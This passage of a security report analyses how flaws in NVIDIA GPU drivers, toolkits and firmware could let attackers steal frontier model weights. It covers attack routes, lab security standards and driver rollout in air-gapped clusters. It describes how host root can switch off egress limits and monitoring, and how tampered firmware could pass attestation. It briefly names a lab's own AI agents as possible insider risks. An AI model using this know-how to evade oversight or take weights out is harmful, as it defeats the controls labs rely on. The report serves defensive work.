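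Lin and colleagues report that NVIDIA's notice on Rowhammer suggests several generations of GPU may be affected, including Hopper and Blackwell, which many frontier clusters use. They also warn that error correction may not be a complete defence. Researchers have defeated it on ordinary server memory by flipping three or more bits at once, which it can miss. These are reasons to keep testing HBM, but they don't show that Rowhammer works on it.

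The attack on the driver carries over more easily because it doesn't depend on the GPU model. Lin and colleagues repeated it on a laptop card and on an L4, a data-centre card, but they simulated the bit flips because they saw no real ones on either. Their result shows that the driver on a data-centre server would be vulnerable to the same attack if an attacker already controlled the GPU's memory, but not how an attacker would gain that control on such a server.

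The attack also depends on how the cluster is set up. It needs unified memory, which NVIDIA has supported on all its GPUs since the Pascal generation, but some virtual GPU configurations switch it off. Lin and colleagues list the attack's effect on MIG and on confidential computing as unknown.

They propose several repairs. The driver could keep page tables away from ordinary data, so that a program couldn't place its own memory next to them. It could also add a cryptographic check to each table entry to expose any change. The simplest repair for the host is to treat all data from the GPU as untrusted, copying it to a separate area and checking its sizes and values before use. Unlike the defences against Rowhammer, this would also help if an attacker controlled the GPU through malicious firmware. A lab could in principle add such checks itself, because they belong in the kernel modules that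 NVIDIA has published.

### A flaw in the monitoring tool

Attackers must be able to run a program on a server to use most driver flaws. However, CVE-2026-47483, a flaw in DCGM Exporter, the tool that publishes GPU health figures, required only network access to the tool. Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* reports that the security firm Lava found the flaw and that NVIDIA rated it 8.2 in a bulletin of 28 July 2026.

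The exporter exposed a debugging feature without a password. An attacker who sent it enough requests at once could use up its memory and crash it, which would leave administrators unable to see the state of their GPUs. The load could also slow down training or other jobs on the same server. The flaw did not give access to weights. Version 4.8.2 fixes the flaw, and current versions leave the debugging feature off unless an administrator enables it.

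In four scans between March and May 2026, Lava also found more than 2,000 servers with these tools open to the internet. The servers belonged to nearly 300 organisations and reported over 12,000 GPUs, including H100, H200 and B300 cards. Anyone could read their figures, including each GPU's exact model and how heavily it was in use, and about a quarter of the servers also exposed the debugging feature. Some were customers' servers at GPU cloud companies such as Lambda and Voltage Park. Voltage Park confirmed that its customers had set up all the exposed exporters on its hardware.

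The exposed figures are useful to an attacker choosing a target, even though twelve thousand GPUs is far fewer than the largest labs have in their clusters and none of the cloud companies named is a frontier developer. Many servers also ran a general monitoring tool that published the firmware versions of their network adapters and, on some, the operating system kernel version. Lava researcher Michael Katchinskiy pointed out that exact versions let an attacker go straight to the matching known flaws.

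## Do these flaws matter to a lab that runs only its own code?

To use almost any of the published flaws in NVIDIA's driver or toolkit, an attacker must first start a container or run a program on a GPU server. A cloud company gives that ability to the strangers who rent its GPUs. A frontier lab is normally the only user of its training cluster, and its engineers build the container images themselves, so it is reasonable to ask whether these flaws threaten the lab at all.

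### The sceptical case

Wiz, whose researchers found the worst toolkit flaws, considers the July 2025 escape most dangerous in managed services where customers run their own containers on shared GPU servers. A malicious customer could steal the data and models of every other customer on the same server. Because the attack arrives inside an image, Wiz advises administrators to first patch servers that run untrusted or public images. Under that advice, a lab that builds all its own images would be a low priority.

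A container escape may also give an attacker very little during a large training run. The run fills whole servers, and the training program holds the weights in its own memory. An attacker who has slipped code into that program can read the weights without leaving the container.

There are also easier ways to steal a model. In *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights from the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that developers sometimes still keep weights on their research machines and laptops. The American research institute RAND (2024) listed 38 ways to steal weights, including bribery, burglary and misconfiguration. It counted at least one known leak of a leading model, and arguably two. The models came from Meta and Mistral, which had both already given copies to outsiders. No public report appears to describe anyone stealing a frontier model through NVIDIA's driver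 or toolkit.

Fixing NVIDIA's software would not make containers a strong barrier, because the Linux kernel has flaws too. Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* cites a count of 5,976 kernel flaws published so far in 2026. Some let code in a container take over the host, and one was still unpatched in the newest Ubuntu release a week before the article. The count and the strongest warnings come from a company that sells AI security tools, but an attacker with no usable NVIDIA flaw may well find a kernel flaw to use instead.

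The lack of known thefts is the weakest part of this case. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so the lab may not notice the theft. According to RAND, most long-running intrusions by skilled groups go undiscovered for years, and many national security experts told its researchers that most state attacks they knew about never became public. The kernel flaws also matter to a lab that relies on containers to keep its own jobs apart.

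### How outside code reaches a lab's own servers

RAND distinguishes five settings in which a lab has to protect a model: training, research on trained models, the lab's own internal use, the public API, and copies that another organisation runs on its own premises. Training comes closest to a sealed cluster with one user. Research clusters also hold trained models, and many more people start jobs on them.

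The table shows where each route for hostile or unreviewed code is likely to apply. Labs publish little about how they run their clusters, so the entries are judgements about typical arrangements.

| Route | Training clusters | Research clusters | Serving clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party images and packages | Yes | Yes, usually with the least review | Yes |
| Customers' code | No | No | Only if it runs on GPU servers |
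| Stolen employee account | If it can start or change runs | Yes | If it can deploy software |
| Malicious insider | Few people have access | Many people have access | Few people have access |
| Shared cloud hosts | Rarely, because runs fill whole servers | Possible for small jobs | Possible for small models |
| Code from the lab's AI agents | If they can start or change runs | Yes | If they can deploy software |

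**Third-party images and packages.** A lab that builds its own images still fills them mostly with other people's code. A typical image starts from a public base image, then adds PyTorch, the CUDA libraries and many smaller packages. RAND describes how attackers replaced torchtriton, a component of PyTorch's pre-release Linux version, with a malicious package that extracted sensitive data from the machines that installed it. A lab whose build system fetched this package would have put the malicious code into its own image.

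Once such a package runs on a GPU server, it can send requests to the kernel driver and exploit any flaw in it. A package that runs code while the lab builds the image can also leave files in the image that the Container Toolkit later mishandles. The July 2025 escape also required an environment variable in the image's settings, and such variables normally come from the base image or the lab's build instructions. An attacker who could replace images in the lab's repository would control both the files and the settings, and Wiz lists a compromised repository among the likely attack routes.

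**Customers' code.** A fine-tuning service usually runs the lab's own code on the customer's data. Features that let a model run programs are riskier, because a customer can influence what code the model writes. RAND cites MathGPT, an application that turned users' questions into Python code. An attacker's prompt made it run code that reached the application's environment variables. This kind of code cannot reach NVIDIA's driver if the lab runs it on separate servers without GPUs. The risk returns if customers can run their own training code or containers on GPU servers.

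**A stolen employee account.** Researchers generally need to run images and programs of their choice, so an attacker may need only one stolen account to run their own. The theft can begin on an employee's personal computer, as it did in the breach of LastPass, a password manager. Attackers got into the computer through a flaw in media software that its maker had fixed more than two years earlier, then recorded the employee's password.

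According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an Anthropic API key and used models outside their assigned work. They took no weights. An API key lets its holder send requests to a model but not run programs on its servers, so the incident is evidence that outsiders can obtain a lab's credentials, but not that they came close to accessing its GPUs.

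A malicious insider with a research account can already run code on GPU servers, and a driver flaw could give them access that the lab withheld. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about many threats but generally agreed that insiders were a significant one.

**Shared cloud hosts.** A lab that rents whole servers doesn't share them with other customers, but one that rents single GPUs for small experiments may. If the cloud separates customers only by containers, without virtual machines, a toolkit flaw could be enough for another customer to reach the lab's data.

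**The lab's own AI agents.** AI agents that write and run code for researchers can start programs that no person has reviewed.

### What control of the host adds

An intruder gains most by starting from a minor job on a server that also runs valuable ones. Suppose a researcher's small test contains a malicious package and shares a server with a job that has loaded a full model. The package can't access that model at first, but with control of the kernel it can read the other job's memory, including the weights and any key that decrypted them.

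If each job gets a whole server, no other job runs beside it, but the scheduler later assigns that server to another job. NVIDIA's kernel modules normally stay loaded between jobs. An intruder who has altered the host's software can wait for a job with more valuable model weights, unless the lab reinstalls that software between jobs.

An attacker who controls one host can also reach others. Many Slurm clusters authenticate users with MUNGE, which keeps the same secret key on every server. An attacker with root on any of those servers can read the key and impersonate other users across the cluster. In Kubernetes, the host holds its own credentials and those of the containers running on it, and Wiz was able to turn the 2024 toolkit escape into control of whole shared clusters at some cloud providers. NotPetya, malware that caused great damage worldwide, also spread by taking passwords from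 the memory of infected computers and using them to enter more machines, according to RAND.

Control of the host gives an intruder less if their code is already inside the program that holds the weights, as in a compromised training run or inference server. The intruder still has to get the weights out. RAND suggests letting researchers work freely on a server that can send out only 400 KB an hour. At that rate, copying a one-terabyte model would take about 285 years, and a compressed or partial copy a tenth of that size would still take more than 28.

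If a program on the GPU server enforces such a limit, an intruder with root on the host can switch it off, along with any monitoring software there. An escape can therefore matter even when the job already has the weights. Root on the host doesn't let the intruder switch off a limit that a separate network device enforces.

RAND also recommends that researchers use weights only through interfaces that never return them in full. A researcher's job then doesn't hold the weights, so a driver flaw on the server behind the interface would be very useful to an insider. RAND notes that many existing workflows, including popular tools for debugging and interpretability research, still give full access to the weights. For a lab that works this way, that access is a larger problem than NVIDIA's flaws.

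An intruder on a research server might want more than model weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the techniques and design knowledge that improve AI systems, which are partly contained in source code and experimental systems. A limit on outbound data that would make stealing a model take decades could still let a few pages of another team's code out within minutes.

These flaws mostly don't matter on a training cluster where a few people start one reviewed program and the servers do nothing else, although third-party packages are still a way in. They do matter on research clusters, where many people run unreviewed code on servers that also handle trained models. Users of a research cluster should not all be able to see the same things, even if they all belong to the same lab.

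### RAND's security levels

RAND's five security levels (SL1 to SL5) describe how well a system should resist increasingly capable attackers. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. The levels are guidance, not a formal standard. The table lists the attackers and some of the measures relevant to GPU servers.

| Level | Attackers a system at this level should usually stop | Example deadline for updates | Other relevant measures |
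|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Two weeks, or a month in difficult cases | Software with a good reputation |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | 21 days on production systems | Security reviews of suppliers |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, corporate spies and insiders | 7 days for critical fixes on production systems | No machines shared with other organisations; minimal outside code with access to weights |
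| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | As SL3 | Confidential computing; hardware limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | As SL3 | Software made in-house or by an extremely reliable supplier |

The sceptic's single-tenant lab already meets part of SL3. At that level, machines that store weights must not run less secure applications, even the lab's own, so small unreviewed experiments would have to run elsewhere.

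RAND treats GPU software as a weak point. It notes that researchers report serious flaws in GPU drivers at a high rate, and it considers platforms such as CUDA and PyTorch too sprawling or too flexible to be reliably secure. Its overviews of the five levels don't mention GPU drivers, but the update deadlines cover all software and firmware. A lab can miss those deadlines because its software distributor releases a fix late. Amazon Linux fixed the July 2026 toolkit flaw 19 days after NVIDIA disclosed it, so a lab that relied on that package and had seven days to install critical fixes would have missed its deadline.

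Fast updates also don't stop an attacker who knows of a flaw before NVIDIA does. RAND tells labs aiming for SL3 to assume that attackers may know of such flaws, and cites an earlier estimate that the median one stays undiscovered by others for five years.

RAND's higher security levels are harder to meet with NVIDIA's closed code. At SL4, RAND no longer trusts software assurances at critical points and calls for source-code audits of hardware. A lab can't audit the GSP firmware without NVIDIA's help. In 2024, RAND judged SL5 not yet achievable and said reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in 2026, is a first attempt to turn that level into requirements for AI data centres.

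### Anthropic's commitments

*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how Anthropic put its existing ASL-3 security standard into practice when it released Claude Opus 4. The controls include limits on outgoing data, two-person approval for access to weights, and restrictions on the software that staff computers can run. The standard is meant to stop criminals, corporate spies and most other attackers outside governments. In May 2025, Anthropic changed a footnote so that the standard excludes all sophisticated insiders and insiders working under a state's influence. An employee who used a driver flaw to get at weights might well count as sophisticated, so a lab could meet this standard without being secure against that attack.

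In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. For more dangerous models, such as those that could replace scarce experts in developing new biological weapons, the policy recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly in line with SL4, but Anthropic says it can't commit to this unilaterally. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that the policy previously committed the company to pausing development if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level.

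The policy's security recommendations don't mention GPU drivers or CUDA. The closest one is to control third-party applications and software updates centrally, as a precaution against opportunistic theft. That would cover NVIDIA's software.

In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, as updated on 19 October 2026, Anthropic added goals for platform security and the physical security of data centres, because it is building more of its own data centres and running more workloads directly on physical servers. On its own servers, Anthropic has to patch the NVIDIA driver itself. It aims to complete a strong majority of its planned security improvements by July 2027. By January 2027 it also wants central records of all critical AI development work, so that it can look for suspicious behaviour by insiders, including its own AI systems. Anthropic doesn't name GPU software in the public version of the roadmap,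 but it has removed some details of its protections from that version.

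## How do driver updates reach a locked-down cluster?

GPU servers cannot fetch their own driver updates if a lab blocks them from the internet or if they are in an air-gapped cluster, which has no network connection to the outside. Someone has to download each release elsewhere, check it, transfer it to the cluster, test it on a few machines and then install it on the rest.

NVIDIA fixed the May 2026 flaws in its R580 driver branch with version 580.159.03. The release notes are dated April 2026 (NVIDIA, 2026), and NVIDIA published its bulletin about the flaws on 18 May. Administrators could therefore have installed the fix at least two and a half weeks before attackers could read about the flaws.

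### Signatures along the way

The table follows a release from NVIDIA to a running server.

| Step | What carries a signature | Who checks it | What a valid signature proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's package repository | The package index (Ubuntu, Debian) or each package (Red Hat) | The package manager that downloads it | Someone with NVIDIA's key published these exact files |
| NVIDIA's container registry | Many of the images | Nobody, unless the administrator sets up a check | The same, for that image |
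| Linux distributor | The distributor's own packages | The package manager | The distributor built or approved the package |
| Cloud machine image | Usually nothing from NVIDIA that the customer can check | The cloud, internally | Nothing directly; the customer trusts the cloud |
| Internal mirror | Often the index, with the organisation's own key | Each GPU server | Someone with the organisation's key approved the import |
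| Loading the kernel modules | Each module | The server's kernel | Someone with a key that the server trusts signed the module |
| Loading the GSP firmware | The firmware | The GPU | Someone with NVIDIA's key signed the firmware |

These signatures show who released the software and that nobody changed it afterwards, but not that it works. In *615 release feedback & discussion*, a thread on NVIDIA's forum, users suspected a packaging fault in the Ubuntu repository for release 615.71.09. The kernel source package was 12 KB, compared with 89 MB for release 610.57.04. One user's upgrade would also have removed the package for the open kernel modules. If NVIDIA's own build process caused the fault, every signature check would have passed.

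NVIDIA also offers a single installer file that an administrator runs as root. Its built-in checksum catches a damaged download, but anyone who altered the file could recalculate the checksum. NVIDIA's *Highlights since R595 Beta Release, 595.45.04*, a driver download page, suggests that a Linux distribution's own packages may work better with the rest of the system.

A tag in a container registry, such as a version number, can later point to a different image, while a digest always identifies the same image because it is a hash of the image's contents. An administrator who records the digest when testing an image can confirm that the fleet receives that image, although the digest alone doesn't show who made it.

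Distributors and cloud providers add a step between NVIDIA and the server, which can take a long time. AWS's *ALAS2023NVIDIA-2026-309* (2026) announced a fix for one of the May driver flaws, CVE-2026-24193, in Amazon Linux on 24 July, 67 days after NVIDIA's bulletin. Eviden, a European supercomputer maker, includes NVIDIA's driver in its own software deliveries. The 13 January version of Eviden's *NVIDIA GPU Display Drivers* (2026) lists the delivery that contains driver 580.95.05, which NVIDIA's *Version 580.95.05(Linux)/581.42(Windows)* (2025) dates to 1 October. Customers of either company could get the driver from NVIDIA sooner, but they would have to do the integration work themselves.

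### Crossing the gap

A machine with internet access downloads the release and checks NVIDIA's signatures. Staff then scan the files and move them into the cluster on a removable drive or through a one-way network link. A server inside the cluster imports them into a mirror, which is a local copy of the repository and the registry.

Signatures can get lost when updates are copied into the cluster. On Ubuntu and Debian, NVIDIA signs the package index, so copying only the package files leaves the signature behind. Red Hat packages contain their signatures. Container image signatures are stored as separate items in the registry, so staff have to copy them too.

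Many organisations re-sign their mirror's index with their own key. The GPU servers then check that key, and only the download machine checks NVIDIA's. Anyone who can add packages to the mirror and sign its index can send software to every server, which the package manager would install as root. The mirror therefore needs as much protection as the servers that depend on it.

The new driver next goes to test machines, ideally one for each combination of server and GPU in the fleet. The organisation runs its normal jobs on them and compares speed, errors and numerical results with those from the old driver. NVIDIA's process doesn't record whether a release passed these tests, but the organisation can sign only the releases its testers approve and configure its servers to reject all others.

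### Loading the modules and the firmware

Secure Boot, a feature of a server's start-up firmware, checks the signature on the boot loader, which in turn checks the Linux kernel. On most distributions, a kernel started this way loads only modules signed with a key it trusts. The distributor's key is normally built into the kernel. The server's owner usually adds another by confirming it at the console during a restart, which is easiest when first setting up the server.

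Organisations have three main ways to get a signed NVIDIA module:

- **The distributor signs it.** SUSE compiles and signs NVIDIA's open modules for its customers. SUSE's *Security update for nvidia-open-driver-G06-signed* describes an update that moved a separate variant for CUDA users to 580.82.07. Servers accept these modules without an extra key.

- **The organisation signs it centrally.** It compiles the modules on a protected build system and adds its own public key to each server once.

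- **Each server signs its own.** Common Linux tools compile the module on the server and sign it with a key stored there. An intruder with root can use that key to sign a malicious module, so the check is of little use against them.

A module's signature also stays valid after someone finds a flaw in it. Unless the organisation revokes the key or blocks the old file, an intruder with root could load an older signed module with known flaws, provided it is compatible with the running kernel.

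The driver package includes the GSP firmware files, so its signature protects them in transit, before the GPU checks them itself. Fixes for firmware flaws, such as those Security NEXT reported in September 2026, therefore normally arrive only with a new driver release. Network adapters and NVSwitch chips get separate firmware updates.

### Branches and matching versions

NVIDIA maintains several driver branches at once. A production branch normally gets fixes for about a year and a long-term branch for three years, while a new feature branch gets them only briefly, until a newer branch replaces it. R535 and R580 are long-term branches. Linuxiac's *NVIDIA 595.99 Linux Driver Improves Linux 7.0 Compatibility* (2026) describes R595 as the current production branch, and UbuntuHandbook's *NVIDIA 615.71.09 Released with Better Windows Gaming on Linux* (2026) calls R615 a new feature branch.

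A long-term branch lets an organisation install fixes without many new features, but support eventually ends. R535 dates from June 2023, so its three years of support ended in June 2026, a few weeks after the May fixes. Old hardware can also tie a cluster to one branch. R580 is the last branch that supports the Volta generation, which includes the V100 data-centre card. TweakTown's *NVIDIA releases new security driver for GTX 750 through GTX 10-series GPUs* (2026) reports that NVIDIA plans security updates for those older generations through 2028.

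Staying on one branch still means frequent updates. NVIDIA published the eighth edition of its R580 release notes in April 2026 and the tenth, for release 580.167.08, in June (NVIDIA, 2026). If each edition covers one release, R580 has had about one release a month since it began in August 2025.

Several other things have to match the driver:

- **The Linux kernel.** A kernel module has to fit the kernel that loads it. Linuxiac reports that release 595.99 improved compatibility with Linux 7.0, so a cluster that wants a newer kernel may need a newer driver first.

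- **Fabric Manager.** On servers with NVSwitch chips, this service has to be the same version as the driver. With the wrong version it doesn't start, and CUDA programs can't use the GPUs.

- **Virtual GPU software.** The host and the virtual machines have separate drivers. AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-24187)* lists fixed versions 20.1, 19.5 and 16.14 for both. A cloud may have to update the host while its customers update their own virtual machines.

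- **CUDA programs.** A newer driver runs programs built with older versions of the CUDA Toolkit. Programs built with a newer toolkit usually run on an older driver if both belong to the same major version of CUDA. NVIDIA's *Version 580.126.16(Linux)* (2026) accordingly lists CUDA 13.x as the match for that driver. To run a CUDA 13 program on R535, an administrator has to add a newer libcuda through a compatibility package, which NVIDIA supports mainly on data-centre GPUs.

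CUDA's compatibility rules make it easier to upgrade a driver than to go back. After a cluster moves from R535 to R580, its researchers may start building images with CUDA 13. If the new driver proves faulty and the cluster returns to R535, many of those images will not run. An organisation can keep the option of going back by delaying the move to CUDA 13 until it trusts the new driver.

The administrator also has to stop every program using the NVIDIA modules on a server before updating its driver, because Linux won't unload modules that are in use. These programs include monitoring agents and Fabric Manager as well as users' jobs. Stopping the jobs on one server can interrupt a training run spread over a thousand servers.

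### How the GPU Operator replaces a driver

On Kubernetes clusters with the GPU Operator, an administrator starts an update by changing the driver version in the Operator's settings. The Operator then works through the servers:

1. It marks each server with the old driver as due for an upgrade and picks the first. By default it upgrades one server at a time.
2. It tells Kubernetes to send no new jobs to that server.
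3. If the administrator has asked for this, it waits for certain jobs to finish. It then removes the remaining containers that use GPUs and, if that isn't enough and the settings allow it, empties the server completely.
4. It restarts the driver container, which unloads the old kernel modules and loads the new ones.
5. It checks that the driver works and puts the server back into service. If the upgrade fails, it marks the server as failed and leaves it for an administrator.

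The standard driver container compiles the kernel modules on each server as it starts. It needs a compiler and files for the exact kernel version, which it normally downloads from the Linux distributor. In an air-gapped cluster, administrators have to mirror those packages and all the Operator's container images, then change the settings so that every download comes from inside the network.

Prebuilt driver images contain modules that are already compiled, so the servers need neither a compiler nor the extra packages, and they start faster. NVIDIA publishes these images for certain Ubuntu kernels, and organisations can build their own for others. They also work well with Secure Boot, because the signing key can stay on the build system. But each image fits only one kernel version, so if an automatic update installs a new kernel before the matching image has reached the mirror, the server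 restarts without a working GPU driver.

The driver container is privileged, so the Operator's upgrade process can also be used to run code as root on every GPU server. Someone who can edit the Operator's settings can choose which image it runs, and someone who can replace images in the internal registry can change the code that an existing version number refers to. Neither attack requires a flaw in NVIDIA's software. Specifying images by digest prevents the second attack, because a replaced image no longer matches, but not the first. An organisation should therefore restrict who can edit these settings as tightly as it restricts root access to the servers.

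### An air-gapped financial customer

In 2026 someone responsible for a financial company's GPU servers asked on NVIDIA's forum whether they had to fix CVE-2026-24187, the worst of the May driver flaws. The post, *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, says the servers are on an air-gapped network and any update needs an offline transfer and a change-control process. The writer had no NVIDIA enterprise support licence, and Dell, the server manufacturer, had referred them to NVIDIA. NVIDIA doesn't appear to have answered publicly.

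The post lists seven groups of servers, all running Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9.8. The first fixed versions for data-centre cards are 535.309.01, 580.159.03 and 595.71.05, according to both NVIDIA's record of the flaw, published by MITRE, and the bulletin figures in ASCII.jp.

| Server and GPUs | Installed driver | Needed for the May flaw | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSS8440, eight A100 | 580.173.02 | 580.159.03 | Fixed |
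| DSS8440, eight A100 (three servers) | 535.261.03 | 535.309.01 | Behind |
| R750xa, four L40S | 535.129.03 | 535.309.01 | Behind |
| R750xa, four L40S | 580.173.02 | 580.159.03 | Fixed |
| R760xa, four H100 NVL | 575.57.08 | No fix listed for R575 | Needs another branch |
| R760, one L4 (three servers) | 580.65.06 | 580.159.03 | Behind |
| XE9680, eight H100 | 580.173.02 | 580.159.03 | Fixed |

If each group without a stated server count is a single server, eight of the 11 servers and 35 of the 55 GPUs lacked the fix. The three groups marked as behind had also missed earlier fixes. Their drivers were older than the fixed versions that the UAE Cyber Security Council lists for October 2025 (580.95.05 and 535.274.02).

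The server on R575 is the easiest to misjudge, because a version missing from a vulnerability record can look safe. In NVIDIA's record, any unlisted version counts as unaffected. Secualive's *NVIDIAのgpu display driverにおける認証の欠如に関する脆弱性* (2026), an entry in a Japanese database, covers another of the May flaws, and its version ranges, which start at 535, 580 and 595, don't include 575.57.08. A security scanner that relied on either source could report this server as safe.

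It almost certainly isn't. The flaw was in both the older R535 and the newer R580, so it was very probably in R575 too. NVIDIA seems to have left R575 out because it no longer fixed that branch. heise's *Nvidia graphics card drivers with holes under Linux and Windows* lists a fixed R575 version in spring 2025, and an August 2025 record in GCVE still lists the branch as affected. By October 2025, R575 was no longer on the list of fixes. The server has to move to R580 or R595.

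The customer could have fixed most of this without a new transfer. Release 580.173.02 contains the May fix and was already inside the air gap. One DSS8440 with A100s and one R750xa with L40S cards were already running it, giving the customer working examples of the change that two of the older groups needed. The L4 servers were already on R580 and needed only a newer release from the same branch. Only the H100 NVL server needed to move to a new branch without a matching server as an example.

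The writer first asked whether the update was mandatory, given that the flaw has a "local" attack vector. Local means that the attacker must be able to run a program on the server, which anyone with an account there can do remotely. The air gap keeps outsiders away from the accounts and makes stolen data harder to remove, but it doesn't stop an employee who already has an account or a malicious package that staff carry in with other software.

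NVIDIA can recommend an update, but only a customer's regulator or the customer's own rules can require it. In May, the UAE Cyber Security Council told organisations to update all affected drivers immediately, in a notice on the website of Abu Dhabi's financial centre. OSG advised its members to start with shared GPU systems and those that have many users or run outside code. By that standard, a closed cluster that many departments share should be updated before its next planned maintenance, but one where a single team runs reviewed programs could wait until then.

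The September 2026 bulletin probably made all seven groups out of date. HardverFokusz.hu lists 615.71.09 among the fixed Linux versions, but none of the customer's servers used R615. The fixed Windows driver for R580 was 582.78. NVIDIA usually releases Windows and Linux drivers from the same branch together, as it did with 582.53 and 580.159.03 in April, so the Linux fix for R580 probably came out around the same time, in late September. The customer's newest driver, 580.173.02, is older than 580.178.04, which was already available in mid-August. The two R535 groups may have had no September fix, because that branch had reached the end of its three years of support.

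### How long does a rollout take?

Frontier labs publish little about how they roll out drivers, so this estimate uses an imaginary air-gapped cluster with 1,000 eight-GPU servers, each running separate jobs. It rests on these assumptions:

- Staff need two days to download, check and transfer the release.
- They try it on test machines for five days.
- They then install it on 20 ordinary servers and watch those, which takes three days in total.
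- After that, they take out 50 servers at a time.
- Each server needs an hour for the change and the checks afterwards.
- Jobs last up to 24 hours.

The first three steps take 10 days. The other 980 servers need 20 batches, which take 20 hours in total if staff stop the jobs. If staff let the jobs finish, each batch can take up to 25 hours, so the 20 batches can take up to about 21 days.

| How staff update the other 980 servers | Time for those servers | Total time |
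|---|---|---|
| 50 at a time, stopping jobs | 20 hours | 11 days |
| 50 at a time, waiting for jobs | 21 days | 31 days |
| One at a time, stopping jobs | 41 days | 51 days |
| One at a time, waiting for jobs | 2.8 years | 2.8 years |

The last two rows use the GPU Operator's default of one server at a time, which suits a small cluster but is far too slow for a large one. If staff instead update a fixed share of the servers at a time, such as 5%, 10,000 servers would take about as long as 1,000, provided the mirror can supply them all.

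Most of the delay comes from waiting. The change itself uses 1,000 server-hours, about 0.14% of the cluster's monthly capacity. Labs that frequently save their jobs' progress can stop them without losing much work and finish the rollout in less than half the time. But even the fastest schedule in the table takes longer than the seven days RAND suggests for critical fixes at its third security level, so a lab would have to shorten testing to meet that deadline.

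On a cluster that runs one large training job, staff can instead stop the job once, update every server in a few hours and restart it. This is the quickest method, but also the riskiest if the new driver has a fault that testing didn't reveal.

### Updating quickly or slowly

Labs have to deal with both known flaws in drivers and bad driver releases. A lab that updates quickly is exposed to known flaws for less time, but it also has less time to learn that a release is bad.

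A fast rollout of 615.71.09 could have finished before NVIDIA disclosed the flaws it fixed. UbuntuHandbook dates the release to 9 September, 21 days before the disclosure. If the imaginary cluster had started that day, the 11-day rollout would have ended on 20 September, ten days before the disclosure, and the 31-day rollout on 10 October, ten days after it.

The lab would have had to start without knowing that the release mattered for security, because NVIDIA's announcements often don't mention security fixes. OSS Malta's *NVIDIA 595.71.05 Released with Only A Single Bug-Fix* describes a release whose only announced change was a fix for programs that stopped displaying after a computer woke from sleep. That release was also the first in the R595 branch to fix CVE-2026-24187. Labs that wait for a security bulletin lose the weeks when only NVIDIA and the people who found the flaw know about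 it. Routinely installing each release from a supported branch is safer.

The same release is also a reason to wait before updating, because 615.71.09 had the suspected packaging fault on Ubuntu. A test machine would have revealed a missing kernel module within minutes, but other faults take longer to appear. According to *NVIDIA GeForce Hotfix Driver 621.35 Addresses Bug Causing Excessive SSD Writes* (2026), two of NVIDIA's Windows drivers for gaming cards kept rewriting a log file, in one user's case at up to 30 GB an hour. NVIDIA released a fix on 20 November, after about a week of complaints. Users could go back to an older driver, but some then risked the return of frozen video and black screens. Servers have the same problem, since going back to an older driver also brings back the flaws that the update fixed.

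Some faults appear only at a scale that no test group can match. NVIDIA's list of fixes for driver 580.178.04, reproduced in an update to the driver package for the FreeBSD operating system, includes a change to how the driver handles certain HBM3E memory failures that NVIDIA had identified across GPUs already in use. Labs that put off this release kept the older, less effective repair for longer, which is also an argument against waiting.

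Waiting longer than the test period helps mainly if other people are running the release in the meantime and reporting problems. This works well for catching crashes and slowdowns, but much less well for catching a deliberately hidden change, which the people running the release may not notice. To benefit from the delay, an air-gapped organisation also has to assign someone outside the gap to follow those reports.

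Labs can update different clusters at different speeds. Research clusters run unreviewed code, so known driver flaws are a greater danger there than a bad driver, and a lab has good reason to update within days. On a training cluster that runs one reviewed job, a bad driver could do more harm than a known flaw that few people are in a position to exploit, so a lab can reasonably wait until the release has run on the research clusters for a few weeks. If both clusters use the same GPUs and driver branch, the research servers give the lab a much larger test group than it could otherwise set aside.

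## What could a malicious NVIDIA update do, and has one ever been shipped?

To exploit a flaw, an attacker must first get a program or container onto a GPU server, and installing NVIDIA's fix blocks the attack. A subverted release is one that somebody has deliberately changed before customers receive it, and customers then install it themselves, as root, on every server they update. Updating quickly, the usual remedy for flaws, spreads a subverted release faster. Staff also carry it across air gaps with the rest of the software.

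NVIDIA is not widely known to have shipped a malicious update. The nearest precedent is a break-in at NVIDIA in 2022, after which criminals signed Windows malware with the company's stolen certificates.

An intruder in NVIDIA's build systems, an employee, or NVIDIA itself under a government order could tamper with a release. If the change came before signing, NVIDIA would sign the altered files as usual, and they would pass every signature check on the way to the servers.

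### What a subverted component could do

The table assumes that a lab installs NVIDIA's compiled files unchanged on servers that run ordinary containers.

| Component | What it could read | What it could alter | How data could leave the server | What might expose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel module | Everything on the server, including the weights in every job | Anything, including what security software on the server reports | Any connection the server has | Comparison with the published source; odd traffic on separate network equipment |
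| GSP firmware | All data in that GPU's memory | The GPU's results, speed and availability | Indirectly, through the kernel driver or other devices | Wrong results; odd messages to the driver |
| CUDA user-mode driver and libraries | The weights, prompts and credentials in each job that loads them | That job's results | Any connection the job has | Unusual system calls or GPU commands; results that differ from another chip's |
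| Container Toolkit | The host's files and those of each container | What each container receives, and the host itself | Any connection the server has | Comparison with the published source; unexpected files or programs on the host |

The firmware would be the hardest component to check, because labs can't read its source code or replace it. Each GPU in a large job usually holds only part of the model, but the same firmware runs on all of them.

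NVIDIA offers a way to check a GPU's firmware remotely, called attestation. The GPU signs measurements of its own state, and an NVIDIA service compares them with reference values, which NVIDIA says come from its own builds of the GPU's start-up firmware. The comparison can catch firmware altered after release. But if somebody altered the firmware inside NVIDIA's build process, the reference values would probably match the altered version, and the GPU would pass.

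A malicious kernel module would have the most power, and it could hide from any monitoring program on the same server, because those programs get their information from the kernel. But labs that compile the modules from NVIDIA's published source wouldn't run it unless the attacker had also put the malicious code in that source, where people could find it.

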